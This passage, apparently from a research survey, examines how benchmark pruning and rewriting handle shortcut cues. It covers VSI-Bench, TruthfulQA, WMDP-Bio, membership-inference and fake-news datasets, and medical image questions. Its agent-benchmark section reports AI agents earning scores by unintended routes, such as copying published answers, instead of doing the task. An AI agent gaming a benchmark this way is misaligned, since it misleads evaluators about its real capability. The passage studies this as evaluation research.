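Brown and colleagues created VSI-Bench-Debiased, the version of VSI-Bench they released, using separate hand-written filters for each question type rather than IBP. The filters used statistics such as how close an object's size is to the average for its category. They removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%.

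They evaluated the deletions with the *vision-blind gap*, a model's score with the video minus its score without it. The table shows the results for LLaVA-Video-7B, a video model they had fine-tuned on 10,000 questions from VSI-Bench's templates.

| Test set | Questions removed | Score with video | Score without video | Vision-blind gap | Gap after equal random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
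| Original | 0% | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 | – |
| IBP, ranking numerical and multiple-choice questions separately | 19.5% | – | – | 12.4 | 12.2 |
| IBP within each question type | 54% | – | – | 14.1 to 14.7 | 12.2 to 12.4 |
| Hand-written filters | 54% | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 | 12.4 |

The vision-blind gap measures how much of a model's score depends on the evidence. It is similar to Shao's ΔEvi, except that it removes the evidence instead of shuffling it. A wider vision-blind gap is good, whereas a wider OOD gap usually means that a model performs worse on unfamiliar data. A model that learns to use the video would have a wider vision-blind gap and probably a narrower OOD gap.

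The published scores imply that the model got about 64% on the deleted questions with the video and 56% without it, a gap of about nine points. The gap on the remaining questions was nearly 17 points. The original gap was a weighted average of the two, so deleting the questions with the smaller gap raised it by 4.3 points. The video still helped on the deleted questions, so the filters removed some useful material along with the guessable answers.

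Removing questions at random left the gap at 12.4 points, so the smaller test size doesn't explain the change. But the remaining questions may still contain shortcuts. Brown and colleagues didn't rerun TsT on the pruned set, and they warn that pruning can create new patterns. For instance, a filter that removes objects of typical size might leave a set in which guessing away from the average works better than before.

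In the less successful IBP run on multiple-choice questions, the average s(x) of the remaining questions fell steadily, from 0.337 after 200 deletions to 0.270 after 1,000, but the vision-blind gap was still 12.4 points at the end of those deletions. Removing the questions with the highest scores will almost always lower the average score, so a lower average is weak evidence that the test now depends more on the video.

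The effect also varied a lot between models. The hand-written filters widened the gap by 6.8 points for Cambrian-S, a model trained for spatial reasoning, and by 2.2 points for InternVL3-9B. For the other four models tested, the gap changed by between −0.5 and 0.9 points. Cambrian-S and InternVL3-9B had the highest blind scores on the original test, so removing the guessable questions could lower their blind scores the most.

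Brown and colleagues used MMMU as a negative control because they had found few patterns to remove there with TsT. They deleted the 100 questions with the largest gains from fine-tuning. The vision-blind gap of another model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points, within the range of 4.6 to 8.8 from 1,000 random deletions. They acknowledge that this control is weak. The same model's gap also barely changed on VSI-Bench-Debiased, so this gap may be a poor measure of whether pruning worked.

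### The cost in coverage

The hand-written filters removed some kinds of question much more often than others. The clearest example is relative direction, where a model must work out where one object lies from the viewpoint of another.

| Relative-direction questions | Original | Kept | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 217 | 212 | 2.3% |
| Medium | 378 | 54 | 85.7% |
| Hard | 373 | 116 | 68.9% |

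The deletion raised the share of easy questions in this task from 22% to 55%. Suppose a model gets 80% of the easy questions, 50% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones, both before and after the deletion. Its score on the task would rise from about 53% to 64%, even though the filter was meant to make the benchmark harder to guess. The 54 remaining medium questions are also too few to measure a model's ability at that level precisely.

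Brown and colleagues therefore treat VSI-Bench-Debiased as a separate test, not a replacement for the original. Changing how scores are averaged solves only part of the problem. Brown and colleagues average over questions, whereas *ReTAC* (2026) gives each of the benchmark's eight tasks equal weight, so a task does not count for less when a filter removes more of its questions. But relative direction is a single task, so equal weighting does not correct the shift from medium to easy questions within it. Equal weighting also raises the weight of route planning, which has only 114 questions, from about 5% of the total score to 12.5%.

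The choice of probe also affects which questions are removed. When the language-model and random-forest versions of TsT each selected 200 questions for removal, they agreed on only about 19. Part of the difference may be that the language-model version ranked questions by the gain from fine-tuning, while the random-forest version ranked them by s(x) itself. Replacing Qwen2-7B with a different language model also changed about 40% of the 1,000 highest-ranked questions. Brown and colleagues conclude that there is no single correct pruned set, which is a good reason to check whether a result holds on more than one.

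*SpatialDuet* (2026) rescores two systems' existing answers on 1,160 of the questions left in the pruned set. One system's lead was about the same as its 6.9-point lead on the fuller test, so its advantage doesn't seem to have come from the deleted questions. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) makes a stronger claim. Its two models lost 6.3 points on the pruned set, scoring 56.4 and 57.0, and it presents this as confirmation of robust spatial cognition. A modest drop can't establish that by itself, since the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video model lost 8.4 points and still scored 32.0 without any video.

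### When the tested models choose the questions

Some filters choose the test questions using the same models being compared. *MIRAGE* (2026) proposes a method called B-Clean, which deletes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. If five models guessed independently on four-option questions, at least one would be right on about 76% of them, so the filter would delete that share even if no question had a shortcut. Real models' guesses are correlated, so fewer questions would be deleted. But adding another model to the comparison would still change which questions remain, so scores from different comparisons would not be based on the same test.

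Taking part in the filtering can also lower a model's score. Suppose a benchmark keeps a question only if fewer than half of four models solve it. When exactly one of the first three solves it, the question stays only if the fourth model fails, so every such question that stays counts against the fourth model. Justin Li proves that a model's own vote can never raise its score on the kept questions, as long as the same answers are used for filtering and scoring.

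Li measured this penalty by simulating filters on stored results. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, a model on the panel lost an average of 4.07 points when the panel had eight models, but only 0.39 points when it had 96. When the models voted with their answers to one style of prompt and Li scored their answers to another, the penalty with eight models was 1.24 points. This second setup is closer to filtering questions using models' answers without the image and then scoring their answers with it. The proof no longer determines the direction of the effect in that setup, and Li didn't test image benchmarks.

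A similar pattern appears in a real benchmark, MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge test MMLU. Its makers removed questions that more than half of a panel of eight models answered correctly, then reviewed the rest. Li compared models on all the MMLU questions and on those that remained. Five of the panel's models did 1.68 points worse on the remaining questions than models of similar overall accuracy that were not on the panel. The later review also removed questions, so the panel filter may not explain the whole difference.

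Most of the changes in ranking involved models that did little better than guessing. Out of 2,775 pairs of models, 261 swapped order on the surviving questions, compared with 16 to 39 on random subsets of the same size. Among the models that scored at least 30%, only 7 of 595 pairs swapped, which is within the range for random subsets. When Li added models derived from the panel's members, 36 pairs showed statistically clear reversals. In each, the model that fell behind was descended from Llama-2, the family that had held four of the panel's eight votes. Li found no clear reversals on three filtered coding benchmarks.

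Deletion can therefore change scores substantially while leaving most rankings intact, but to judge a particular comparison, a reader needs to know which models filtered the questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026) doesn't report its screening models, the threshold they had to reach or the number of questions they removed, and it acknowledges that the effect on its rankings is unknown.

### Filters that select for something else

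A filter that removes a real shortcut can also accidentally change the population of questions. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, tested whether models had memorized SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. They gave models a bug report, but not the code, and asked which files the fix had changed. They paired each benchmark report with a similar non-benchmark report from the same software project. A higher score on the benchmark reports than on the non-benchmark reports might be a sign of memorization.

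The shortcut was that some reports named the file, including 63 of the 199 benchmark reports and 57 of the 199 comparison reports. Yang and colleagues deleted every pair in which either report named a file, which removed 98 pairs. The remaining benchmark reports averaged 172 words, against 328 for the deleted ones, presumably because a longer report has more chances to name a file. The deletion also changed the mix of projects. Sphinx, a documentation tool, accounted for 22% of the kept pairs but 8% of the deleted ones.

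After one more pair was removed for a different reason, the two models did 7 and 10 points better on the benchmark reports, but both 95% intervals included zero. The filter was sensible, since a model can't show that it remembers a file name when the name is in the question. But the results apply to short reports, and it is unclear whether they would hold for longer ones.

*Know2Guess* (2026) gives a more extreme example. It tests whether models answer questions they know and admit when they don't know. Meng, Zhang and colleagues tagged the answerable questions by the risk that models had seen them in training, based on the wording of the source, how well known the topic was and how stereotyped the answer was. Of the 867 answerable test questions, 531 were high-risk, and deleting them changed the ranking considerably.

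| Model | Parameters | All 867 questions | 336 questions after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 48.3% (1st of 9) | 50.9% (2nd) |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 24 billion | 44.2% (2nd) | 34.5% (5th) |
| FLAN-T5-Base | 0.25 billion | 29.6% (5th) | 52.7% (1st) |

A change in the mix of questions is a more likely explanation for these results than that the larger Mistral model had memorized the high-risk questions and the tiny FLAN-T5-Base was the most knowledgeable. FLAN-T5-Base scored 64% on the benchmark's commonsense questions but only 4% on trivia, though both figures include some unanswerable questions. If the deletion removed mostly trivia and kept mostly commonsense questions, it would favor this model even if no model had memorized anything.

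Meng and colleagues tried to separate risk from subject matter by comparing high-risk and low-risk questions of the same domain, type and build category, but they could match only ten questions from each group. In this comparison, Mistral did 10 points worse on the high-risk questions. It did 9 points better on them when the questions were matched on domain alone, and 42 points better when they were matched on build category alone. The researchers describe the risk labels as "strongly entangled with benchmark composition" and don't claim that the results measure memorization. Deleting the high-risk group from this benchmark mostly changes what the benchmark tests.

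### Cleaning a truthfulness benchmark

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, cleaned the two-answer version of TruthfulQA, which has 790 questions about common misconceptions, each with a true and a false answer. They trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as length, hedging and the number of negative words. Without seeing the questions, it identified answers as true or false with 68.9% accuracy. The word "nothing", for instance, appears in 61 true answers and no false ones.

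Their method, Audit-Prune, gives each question a score for how much its two answers reinforce these patterns:

b_i = Σ_f |β_f| |Δz_{i,f}|, summed over the features where the pair follows the overall pattern

Here Δz_{i,f} is the difference between the true and false answers to question *i* on feature *f*, measured in standard deviations, and β_f is the weight the classifier gives that feature. A pair scores high if its true answer has many more negative words than its false one, because true answers have more negative words on average. A counterexample that goes against the pattern on every feature scores zero, so it is not deleted early.

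Audit-Prune deletes the question with the highest score, refits the classifier and repeats. It stops when the classifier's AUC falls to a target, set here to 0.53. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random true answer above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The method then restores any deleted question that doesn't push the AUC back above the target. In the released version, this restored 89 questions, for a total of 476.

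The classifier's accuracy fell to 52.2%, and its AUC fell from 0.715 to 0.528. Randomly deleting questions until the set was the same size left the AUC at 0.715, and AFLite lowered it only to 0.603. Refitting was essential, because when Namjoo and colleagues ranked all the questions once and deleted them in that order, the AUC never fell below 0.583. The ranking of fourteen language models stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.915 between the full and cleaned sets. The average correlation for random subsets was 0.961, and 8% of those subsets had a lower correlation than the cleaned set.

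The subject matter changed more. The cleaned set kept all 11 questions in one category about location, but only 6 of 22 about superstitions, 3 of 16 about nutrition and 1 of 10 about politics. Such losses are hard to avoid because the right answer often includes a negation. For example, the true answer to "What happens if you break a mirror?" is that nothing in particular happens. Deleting such questions weakens the shortcut but also removes good tests of whether a model repeats superstitions.

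A model that does well on the 476 questions probably isn't relying only on these six features. It could still be using others, including patterns that appear only when the question and answer are read together, as Feng and colleagues warned. The six features could also still mislead a classifier trained on the cleaned set. In a further experiment, the researchers had a language model generate 131 new questions whose false answers had the negation, hedging and length typical of true ones, and then checked every answer themselves. The six-feature classifier got all 131 wrong, whether it was trained on the full TruthfulQA or the cleaned version. After cleaning, the features were too weakly related to truth to classify most TruthfulQA answers, but the relationship still ran in the same direction, so the classifier failed when the cues were strong and reversed.

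Classifiers built on language models benefited more when researchers used the cleaned set as training data. On the same 131 questions, one based on Llama-3.2-3B rose from 26.7% to 45.0%, while training on random subsets of 476 questions gave an average of 24.2%. Eight of the nine classifiers improved, five of them by a statistically significant amount. But these results concern deletion from training data. Removing questions from TruthfulQA before scoring an existing model would not have made that model any less likely to favor a confident denial.

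### WMDP-Bio Robust

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models on data from which they had filtered out text about potentially dangerous biology, and wanted to know whether the models lacked that knowledge. The standard test, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 four-option questions, but always choosing the longest option scores 46%, so a model could appear to know biology it had never learned.

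O'Brien and colleagues gave three other language models the answer options without the questions, and each model got between 50% and 55% right. They deleted the 405 questions that all three answered correctly and kept the other 868 as a test set called WMDP-Bio Robust. Three models guessing independently would all be right on only about 20 of the 1,273 questions, so luck can't explain most of the deletions.

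| Training data | All questions | 405 deleted questions | 868 kept questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Weakly filtered | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |
| Strongly filtered | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |

The full-test score in the first row is the weighted average of its two parts. The deleted questions make up 31.8% of the test, and 0.318 × 73.33 + 0.682 × 43.20 gives 52.79. In the last row, the two parts average 39.28, which doesn't quite match the full-test score. The model trained on strongly filtered data scores lowest on the full test, while the one trained on weakly filtered data scores lowest on the kept questions. The difference on the kept questions is seven questions, too few to rank the two models.

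The deleted questions may have tested some biology knowledge as well as test-taking tricks. Filtering biology text out of the training data lowered accuracy on them by 17 to 24 points, compared with about 9 points on the kept questions. If they had tested only tricks such as choosing the longest option, the filtering should have made little difference. A model that knows some biology can often recognize a true statement among the options without seeing the question, so the screening models may have used that knowledge too. Accuracy on the kept questions also had less room to fall, because it was already closer to the 25% expected from guessing.

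Losing some valid questions is acceptable for O'Brien and colleagues' purpose. A score near 25% on WMDP-Bio Robust suggests that a model lacks the knowledge, or at least can't use it in this format. A high score is harder to interpret, because the remaining questions may contain shortcuts that the three screening models didn't find.

### The generator and the models trained on it

At best, deleting test questions produces a harder set with fewer guessable answers, but it doesn't change the process that generated the questions. VSI-Bench's templates still produce questions about dishwashers, which are all nearly the same size, and anyone who uses the templates to make more questions will reproduce the pattern. Brown and colleagues did this when they generated their 10,000 training questions from different scenes. Fine-tuning on those questions raised LLaVA-Video-7B's score on the original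 VSI-Bench by 20.4 points with the video and 18.8 points without it.

On VSI-Bench-Debiased, the same fine-tuning raised the score by 17.4 points with the video and 11.7 without it. The gain without the video was about two-thirds of the gain with it, down from about nine-tenths on the original test. Pruning the test reduced how much the shortcuts could raise the score, but the model had already learned them and could use them wherever else they worked.

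Shortcuts may also lower a model's scores on tests where they don't work. *Beyond 3D VQAs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised models' scores on VSI-Bench but lowered them on three other spatial benchmarks, by as much as 7.7%. It attributes the drop to memorized patterns in the training data. A pruned test can help reveal such a problem before deployment, but fixing it requires changing the training data or method.

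## Why no subset repairs a label that ignores the evidence

Deletion only selects from labels the protocol has already produced, so it can't add information they lack. Shao draws a similar conclusion from the synthetic HotpotQA experiment but doesn't prove it, and the argument below is a reconstruction, not Shao's own. It applies to labels that don't depend on the evidence and to datasets with no counterexamples to the shortcut. Deletion can correct some other biased protocols.

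### The argument

Let each item have a label Y, evidence E and metadata M, where M includes the wording of the question.

1. The protocol sets every label by a rule that uses only metadata, so Y = f(M).
2. Post-hoc deletion removes some items and leaves the others unchanged.
3. Every remaining item therefore still has the label f(M).
4. If the remaining items have different labels, metadata still predicts all of them. If they all have the same label, there is nothing left to predict.

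These steps don't depend on how the auditor chose the items, so a better shortcut statistic would not help. Shao's synthetic NQ-style task seems to satisfy the first premise. When Shao changed the answer type of the held-out items and kept the evidence fixed, every label changed.

Real labelling rules are often noisier. A script might label 75% of one type of question "yes" and 25% of another, choosing at random within each type. Metadata then predicts the labels imperfectly, but the evidence still adds nothing, because Y is independent of E given M. Suppose a filter keeps each item with a probability s(M, Y) that depends only on its metadata and label. By Bayes' rule, the remaining labels have these probabilities:

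P(Y | M, E, kept) = P(Y | M) s(M, Y) / Σ_y P(y | M) s(M, y)

The evidence E doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so it still adds no information about the label after the deletion. The filter can make metadata less predictive. If it makes the labels equally common for every value of M, neither metadata nor evidence predicts them.

An invented example has 800 yes/no questions, half beginning with "Is" and half with "Does". For each wording, 200 passages support "yes" and 200 support "no". The middle columns give the number of items labelled "yes", then the number labelled "no".

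| | "Is", passage supports yes | "Is", passage supports no | "Does", passage supports yes | "Does", passage supports no | Best accuracy from wording | Accuracy from passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 200 / 0 | 200 / 0 | 0 / 200 | 0 / 200 | 100% | 50% |
| Fixed rule, "Does" deleted | 200 / 0 | 200 / 0 | – | – | 100% | 50% |
| Fixed rule, only labels that match the passage | 200 / 0 | – | – | 0 / 200 | 100% | 100% |
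| Noisy rule | 150 / 50 | 150 / 50 | 50 / 150 | 50 / 150 | 75% | 50% |
| Noisy rule, labels balanced for each wording | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50% | 50% |
| Noisy rule, only labels that match the passage | 150 / 0 | 0 / 50 | 50 / 0 | 0 / 150 | 75% | 100% |

Balancing the noisy labels removes the shortcut completely, so an auditor who checked only the wording would approve the result. But half of the remaining labels contradict their passages, so a model that interpreted every passage correctly would score no better than guessing.

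A filter that also uses the evidence can do better. If someone reads every passage and deletes the items with the wrong label, the passage predicts all the remaining labels. Under the noisy rule, this person could then keep 50 items from each column and have 200 sound questions with no shortcut in the wording. This subset depends on the reader's judgment, because the script's labels matched the passages only by chance. The reader could instead have corrected the 400 wrong labels and kept all 800 questions. If a model does the filtering, the remaining labels will match that model's judgments, including its mistakes.

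Under the fixed rule, even a perfect reader can't remove the shortcut by deleting examples. The 400 matching labels are all true, but every "Is" question has the answer "yes" and every "Does" question has the answer "no", so a model that uses the first word gets the same score as one that uses the passage. The data lacks *overlap*, which requires both labels to occur at every value of the shortcut. Without overlap there are no counterexamples to the shortcut, and deletion can't create any.

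*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) makes the related argument that too little balancing of language datasets leaves spurious correlations, while too much discards meaningful signal. This tradeoff exists only if the labels contain some signal. Synthetic HotpotQA's labels may contain none, since its ΔEvi was zero, but that result doesn't prove that the labels are independent of the passages.

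### Benchmarks for detecting training data

A *membership inference attack* is an attempt to determine whether a text was in a model's training data. The evidence is the model's behaviour, such as how well it predicts each successive word of the text. To test such an attack, researchers need texts from the training data (members) and texts from outside it (non-members).

For most large language models, researchers assemble these texts after the model's release. They usually take members from texts published before the developer stopped collecting data, and non-members from texts published afterward. The labels can all be true, but the publication date determines them. The two groups therefore don't overlap in date, and an attack can succeed by telling old texts from new ones.

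Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, trained a simple classifier on word counts to separate members from non-members without using the language model. The table compares the classifier's AUC (0.5 is guessing) with that of published attacks on the same collections.

| Collection | Word-count classifier | Published attack | Some telling words |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia events) | 0.99 | 0.74 | 2014, 2022, 2023 |
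| BookMIA (copyrighted books) | 0.94 | 0.88 | didn, wasn, upon |
| Project Gutenberg books | 0.97 or higher | 0.86 | gutenberg, ebook |
| arXiv papers | 0.69 | 0.68 | 2007, 2010 |
| ArXivMIA (paper abstracts) | 0.60 | – | training, github |
| StackMIA (Stack Exchange posts) | 0.61 | – | magnetic, surface |

On four of the collections, the classifier did at least as well as the attacks, even though it couldn't have detected memorization. The attacks' scores on these collections are therefore poor evidence that they detected memorization, though they may have detected some.

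Removing the obvious cues didn't solve the problem. The Gutenberg collection already matched members and non-members by original publication year, between 1850 and 1910, but the classifier still separated them using the standard text that Project Gutenberg adds to its books, which has changed over time. When Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last tenth of every book, the AUC was still 0.89, because books that Project Gutenberg released later contained less old-fashioned formatting and fewer offensive words. Paper abstracts rarely contain dates, but their topics change over time, which was enough for an AUC of 0.60.

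Choosing texts written close together in time worked much better. For OpenLLaMA, whose training data are public, Meeus and colleagues compared papers from February 2023, the last month before the cutoff, with papers from March. The word-count classifier's AUC was only 0.53, and the attacks also did little better than guessing. The date still determined every label, as it must in any subset, but papers written a month apart are so similar that the classifier could barely infer the date from the text. A subset can therefore be useful if it keeps the model from detecting the shortcut, even though the shortcut remains in the metadata.

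Deletion can also create a shortcut. The Pile, a large public training corpus, has a random split between training and test texts, and the word-count classifier could barely separate the two. But many test texts overlap heavily with the training data, so it is unclear whether they should count as non-members. In earlier work, Duan and colleagues therefore deleted the test texts with the most overlap. When they removed only texts that shared more than 80% of their 13-word sequences with the training data, the split stayed close to random for everything except computer code. A stricter rule, which removed texts sharing more than 20% of their seven-word sequences, made training and test texts easy to tell apart in some groups. The classifier's AUC was 0.78 for PubMed articles, 0.73 for arXiv papers and 0.86 for code, compared with 0.48 to 0.51 on the original split.

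This filter depended on both the text and the label, since it removed only non-members. The non-members that remained were unusual texts, so unusual text became a sign of non-membership. The newer benchmark *OLMo-Detect* (2026) also filters non-members for overlap, but it then matches the distributions of members and non-members.

On the mildly filtered data, excluding code, 11 attacks had AUCs between 0.47 and 0.54 against a model with 6.9 billion parameters. *Excess Separability* (2026) likewise concludes that reported attack success on large language models comes largely from how researchers built the two sets, and that the true signal for a single text is small. Researchers still build sets this way. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (Baidoo and Diboo, 2026) describes after-the-fact collection as a recurring pattern in the studies it reviews.

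### Why later data can't supply the missing comparison

An author who wants to prove that a company trained a model on a particular book needs a test with a known false positive rate, which is how often the test would flag a model trained without the book. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that outsiders can't estimate this rate for a large commercial model. Outsiders would need to train similar models without the book, but they don't know the training data and couldn't afford the training.

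Testing the existing model on other texts doesn't measure how often the test would wrongly accuse models that were never trained on the text in question. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, models trained without a certain text have, by chance, a loss of 0 on it half the time and 1 the other half. Their loss on every other unseen text is 1. A test that treats a loss below 0.5 as proof of training would wrongly accuse half of those models, but someone who checked it on the other unseen texts would find no false positives, however many they used.

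Choosing texts from just before and after the cutoff reduces the effect of changes in language, but it provides little evidence about older texts. The official cutoff may also be inaccurate. The developer may have collected a particular source months before the cutoff, in which case the supposed members from that source were never in the training data.

Publishing a text changes the rest of the web, which makes unpublished drafts a worse comparison than they seem. Suppose J. K. Rowling had chosen the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model trained on none of the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because it would have learned the name from reviews and encyclopedia articles.

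Zhang and colleagues think membership inference can be studied. Researchers can test attacks on models with a known random split, such as those trained on the Pile. But they can't create such a split for a finished model if its developer never provided one.

### News articles labelled by publisher

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examines a popular dataset for detecting fake news. It contains 21,417 real articles from one news agency, Reuters, and 23,481 fake ones from outlets that fact-checking organisations had flagged. No publisher appears in both groups, so the publisher determines the label. This resembles the invented example in which the answer to every "Is" question is "yes".

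The dataset's subject field also has no values in common between the groups. A classifier given only that field reached the maximum F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, of 1.000. With only the text, a simple classifier scored 0.9935. After Verma removed thousands of duplicates and the agency's name, which appeared in 99.2% of the real articles, the score was still 0.9814. It was 0.926 even after Verma deleted the 1,000 most informative words from the vocabulary, because the remaining differences in house style were enough to identify most articles.

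A more capable model relied on the shortcut at least as heavily. DistilBERT, a small transformer, beat the best simple classifier on familiar topics, with an F1 of 0.9993 compared with 0.9905. On unfamiliar topics, after Verma adjusted for the smaller share of fake articles, DistilBERT scored about 0.69 and the simple classifier about 0.94.

According to Verma, no publisher in the dataset has both true and false articles, so the training objective doesn't favour a rule based on truth over one based on house style. Deleting articles can't give any publisher both kinds.

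When Verma tested the models on LIAR, a separate set of fact-checked political statements, their AUCs were between 0.54 and 0.57. All were less accurate than labelling every statement real. This is strong evidence that the models hadn't learned a general way to detect false claims, but it doesn't isolate the effect of publisher. LIAR's statements average 18 words and the news articles more than 400, so the change in format probably explains some of the failure. Verma also doesn't show that no model could learn about truth from the news dataset.

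### Negative examples that show how they were made

Some protocols create the shortcut when they make negative examples. In *ChainCheck*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied benchmarks that test whether a set of passages contains enough evidence to answer a question. Suppose the question is where a film's director was born. One passage names the director and another gives that person's birthplace. To make a negative example, a researcher has to break the link between them.

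Han and colleagues tried three ways of doing this on MuSiQue, a benchmark of multi-step questions, and measured how well a classifier could spot the negatives from surface features such as length and overlap with the question. The classifier's AUC was 0.96 when they removed all the supporting passages, 0.92 when they removed one, and 0.57 when they replaced the director's name in the second passage.

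Replacing the name seemed to fix the problem, but it left a different cue. On 2,214 pairs built from HotpotQA, Han and colleagues used a language model to rate how natural each passage was, without comparing the passages with one another. These ratings separated original from broken sets with an AUC of 0.997, so a near-perfect score was possible without checking the link. The 11 evaluated systems scored between 0.732 and 0.998.

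Every positive example in this comparison is unedited and every negative is edited, so no subset can separate whether the link is intact from whether the text was edited. Han and colleagues therefore made a new kind of item by changing the name consistently in both passages, which edits the text but keeps the link intact. They say the remaining combination, a broken link without any intervention, can't be constructed. Removing a passage comes closest, but it leaves another trace by making the set less relevant to the question.

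The new items revealed much that the ordinary score had hidden. On 2,276 HotpotQA pairs, an untrained language-model judge chose an intact set over a broken one about 82% of the time when both contained edits. It also chose an unedited set over an edited one about 80% of the time when both were intact. The first comparison was slightly unfair because the intact set had two edited passages and the broken set had only one. When both sets had two edited passages, the judge chose the intact set about 97% of the time.

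The judge was therefore responding to the broken link as well as to the edit. But in a related control, checking only whether the same name appeared in both passages was enough to get the maximum score. So Han and colleagues describe the systems as sensitive to matching names and don't claim that they reason across passages.

### When overlap makes a correction possible

The main objection to a general impossibility claim is that statisticians routinely correct for biased groups. In a study without random assignment, healthier patients may be more likely to take a drug, and researchers can adjust for this if some similar patients didn't take it. Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, apply the same idea to membership. They estimate π(x), the probability that an item with features x is a member, and give each non-member this weight:

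π(x) / (1 − π(x))

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Members were 90% clean images and 10% noisy ones, and non-members had the reverse proportions. The unadjusted attack had an AUC of about 0.72. Weighting lowered the AUC to 0.63, close to the 0.65 that Even and colleagues measured when members and non-members came from the same mixture.

If each group has 1,000 images, the non-members include 100 clean images and 900 noisy ones. A clean image has a 90% chance of being a member, so each clean non-member gets a weight of 9. Each noisy non-member gets a weight of 1/9. The weighted non-members then count as 900 clean images and 100 noisy ones, the same mixture as the members.

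Deletion can also remove the bias here. Keeping all 100 clean non-members and a random 11 of the noisy ones also gives a mixture of about 90% clean and 10% noisy images. Weighting is usually preferable, because deletion discards 889 images.

Both methods fail without overlap. If every clean image were a member, π(x) would be 1 for clean images, so computing the weight would require dividing by zero, and there would be no clean non-members to count more heavily or to keep. Results become unstable when overlap is slight. At π(x) = 0.99, one non-member counts as 99, so a few unusual items can dominate the result.

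Members and non-members have to overlap in the features that could affect the score, but not necessarily in every attribute. Even and colleagues also trained a small language model on titles of White House statements from the Biden administration and used titles from the second Trump administration as non-members. The dates don't overlap at all, and the unadjusted AUC was above 0.95. Weighting by the wording of the titles lowered it to about 0.6, which matched the result of a comparison with held-out Biden-era titles. The correction would probably be much less reliable on WikiMIA, where the words almost always reveal the group. It also depends on a good estimate of π(x), since a cue that the estimate misses can still bias the result.

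Using only metadata and labels, either method can work only if both labels occur at each value of the shortcut and, among items with the same value, the label still depends on the evidence. In the invented example, the noisy script produces both labels at each value, but they don't depend on the evidence, so neither method can work.

Medical data often meet both conditions. *When More is Less* (2023) combined datasets from hospitals with different rates of disease, which made the hospital a shortcut for the diagnosis. Deleting patients to balance the rates often but not always improved performance on the worst group. The benefit was more consistent when the researchers held dataset size fixed, which suggests that the loss of data caused some of the failures.

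### Agent benchmarks

Benchmarks for AI agents test models on tasks such as repairing software or researching a question. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026; not the Shao who wrote the HotpotQA audit) says that such a benchmark has a valid protocol only if a model needs the intended ability to earn a high score. The protocol includes the files and websites an agent can reach, the feedback it receives and the program that scores it. If any of these provides another way to earn points, such as a published answer the agent can copy, a high score no longer shows that the agent has the ability.

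The parallel with metadata-based labels is imperfect, because a capable agent can still complete the task as intended. The problem is closer to missing overlap, since you can't tell from the score alone whether an agent solved the task or found the other route, although you sometimes can from a record of what it did. The researchers examined 2,385 such records from 15 benchmarks, some of which were chosen because they looked suspicious. The share of records with a problem that affected the score ranged from zero to 67% across benchmarks, so the fault is serious in some and apparently absent from others.

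Deleting tasks can remove a shortcut that exists in a single task, such as a published answer, but not one in the shared environment or the scoring program. Shao, Chen and colleagues say a repair must change the part of the protocol that created the shortcut, and warn that newly written tasks can still contain it. A stronger agent may also find a shortcut that earlier agents missed.

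## Changing the protocol instead, and testing whether a repair worked

Benchmark makers can rewrite items instead of deleting them, add counterexamples to the shortcut, or rebuild the labels and collection rules. The right choice depends on what caused the shortcut. In the invented benchmark, where 380 of 400 yes/no questions have the answer "yes", adding several hundred questions with the answer "no" would remove the shortcut if the existing labels are correct for their passages. If a script assigned the labels without using the passages, somebody has to relabel the questions, because neither rewording them nor adding more questions labeled by the same script would help.

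### Rewriting questions

A rewrite keeps a question in the benchmark and changes only the wording that gives away the answer. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this on multiple-choice questions about medical images. Many of these questions barely required the image. Across six datasets, 13 model configurations scored an average of 62.6% with the full question and 54.0% without the image.

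The researchers looked for cues in the answer options and had the language model GPT-5.4 propose small edits to remove them. The edits did not change the image, the question or which option was correct. The researchers ran 17 model configurations on both versions of each question, 20 times each.

| Cue in the answer options | Question pairs | Change in accuracy after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The correct option is the longest | 306 | −6.58 points |
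| Only the correct option specifies a location, target, range or similar detail | 101 | −4.77 points |
| Wrong options use words such as "always" or "only" | 101 | −3.50 points |

Each question is its own control, so a change in the mix of topics can't explain these drops, whereas it could after a deletion. Reviewers judged 142 of 150 sampled edits medically valid.

The length result may overstate how much the cue had helped. The instructions to GPT-5.4 required at least one wrong option to end up at least five characters longer than the correct one, which reverses the cue instead of removing it. After the edits, models chose the edited wrong options 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.9 points less often. Some models may have followed the length cue to a wrong answer.

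Wang and colleagues warn against blanket deletion because medical questions are scarce and the same feature can be a shortcut in one question and evidence in another. A chest tube, for example, may reveal the diagnosis or may be the finding the question asks about. But they could directly repair only 15 of the 65 cases where text in the image gave away the answer. Where a medical device was a confirmed shortcut, they preferred to exclude the question, since editing the device out of the image could alter its medical content.

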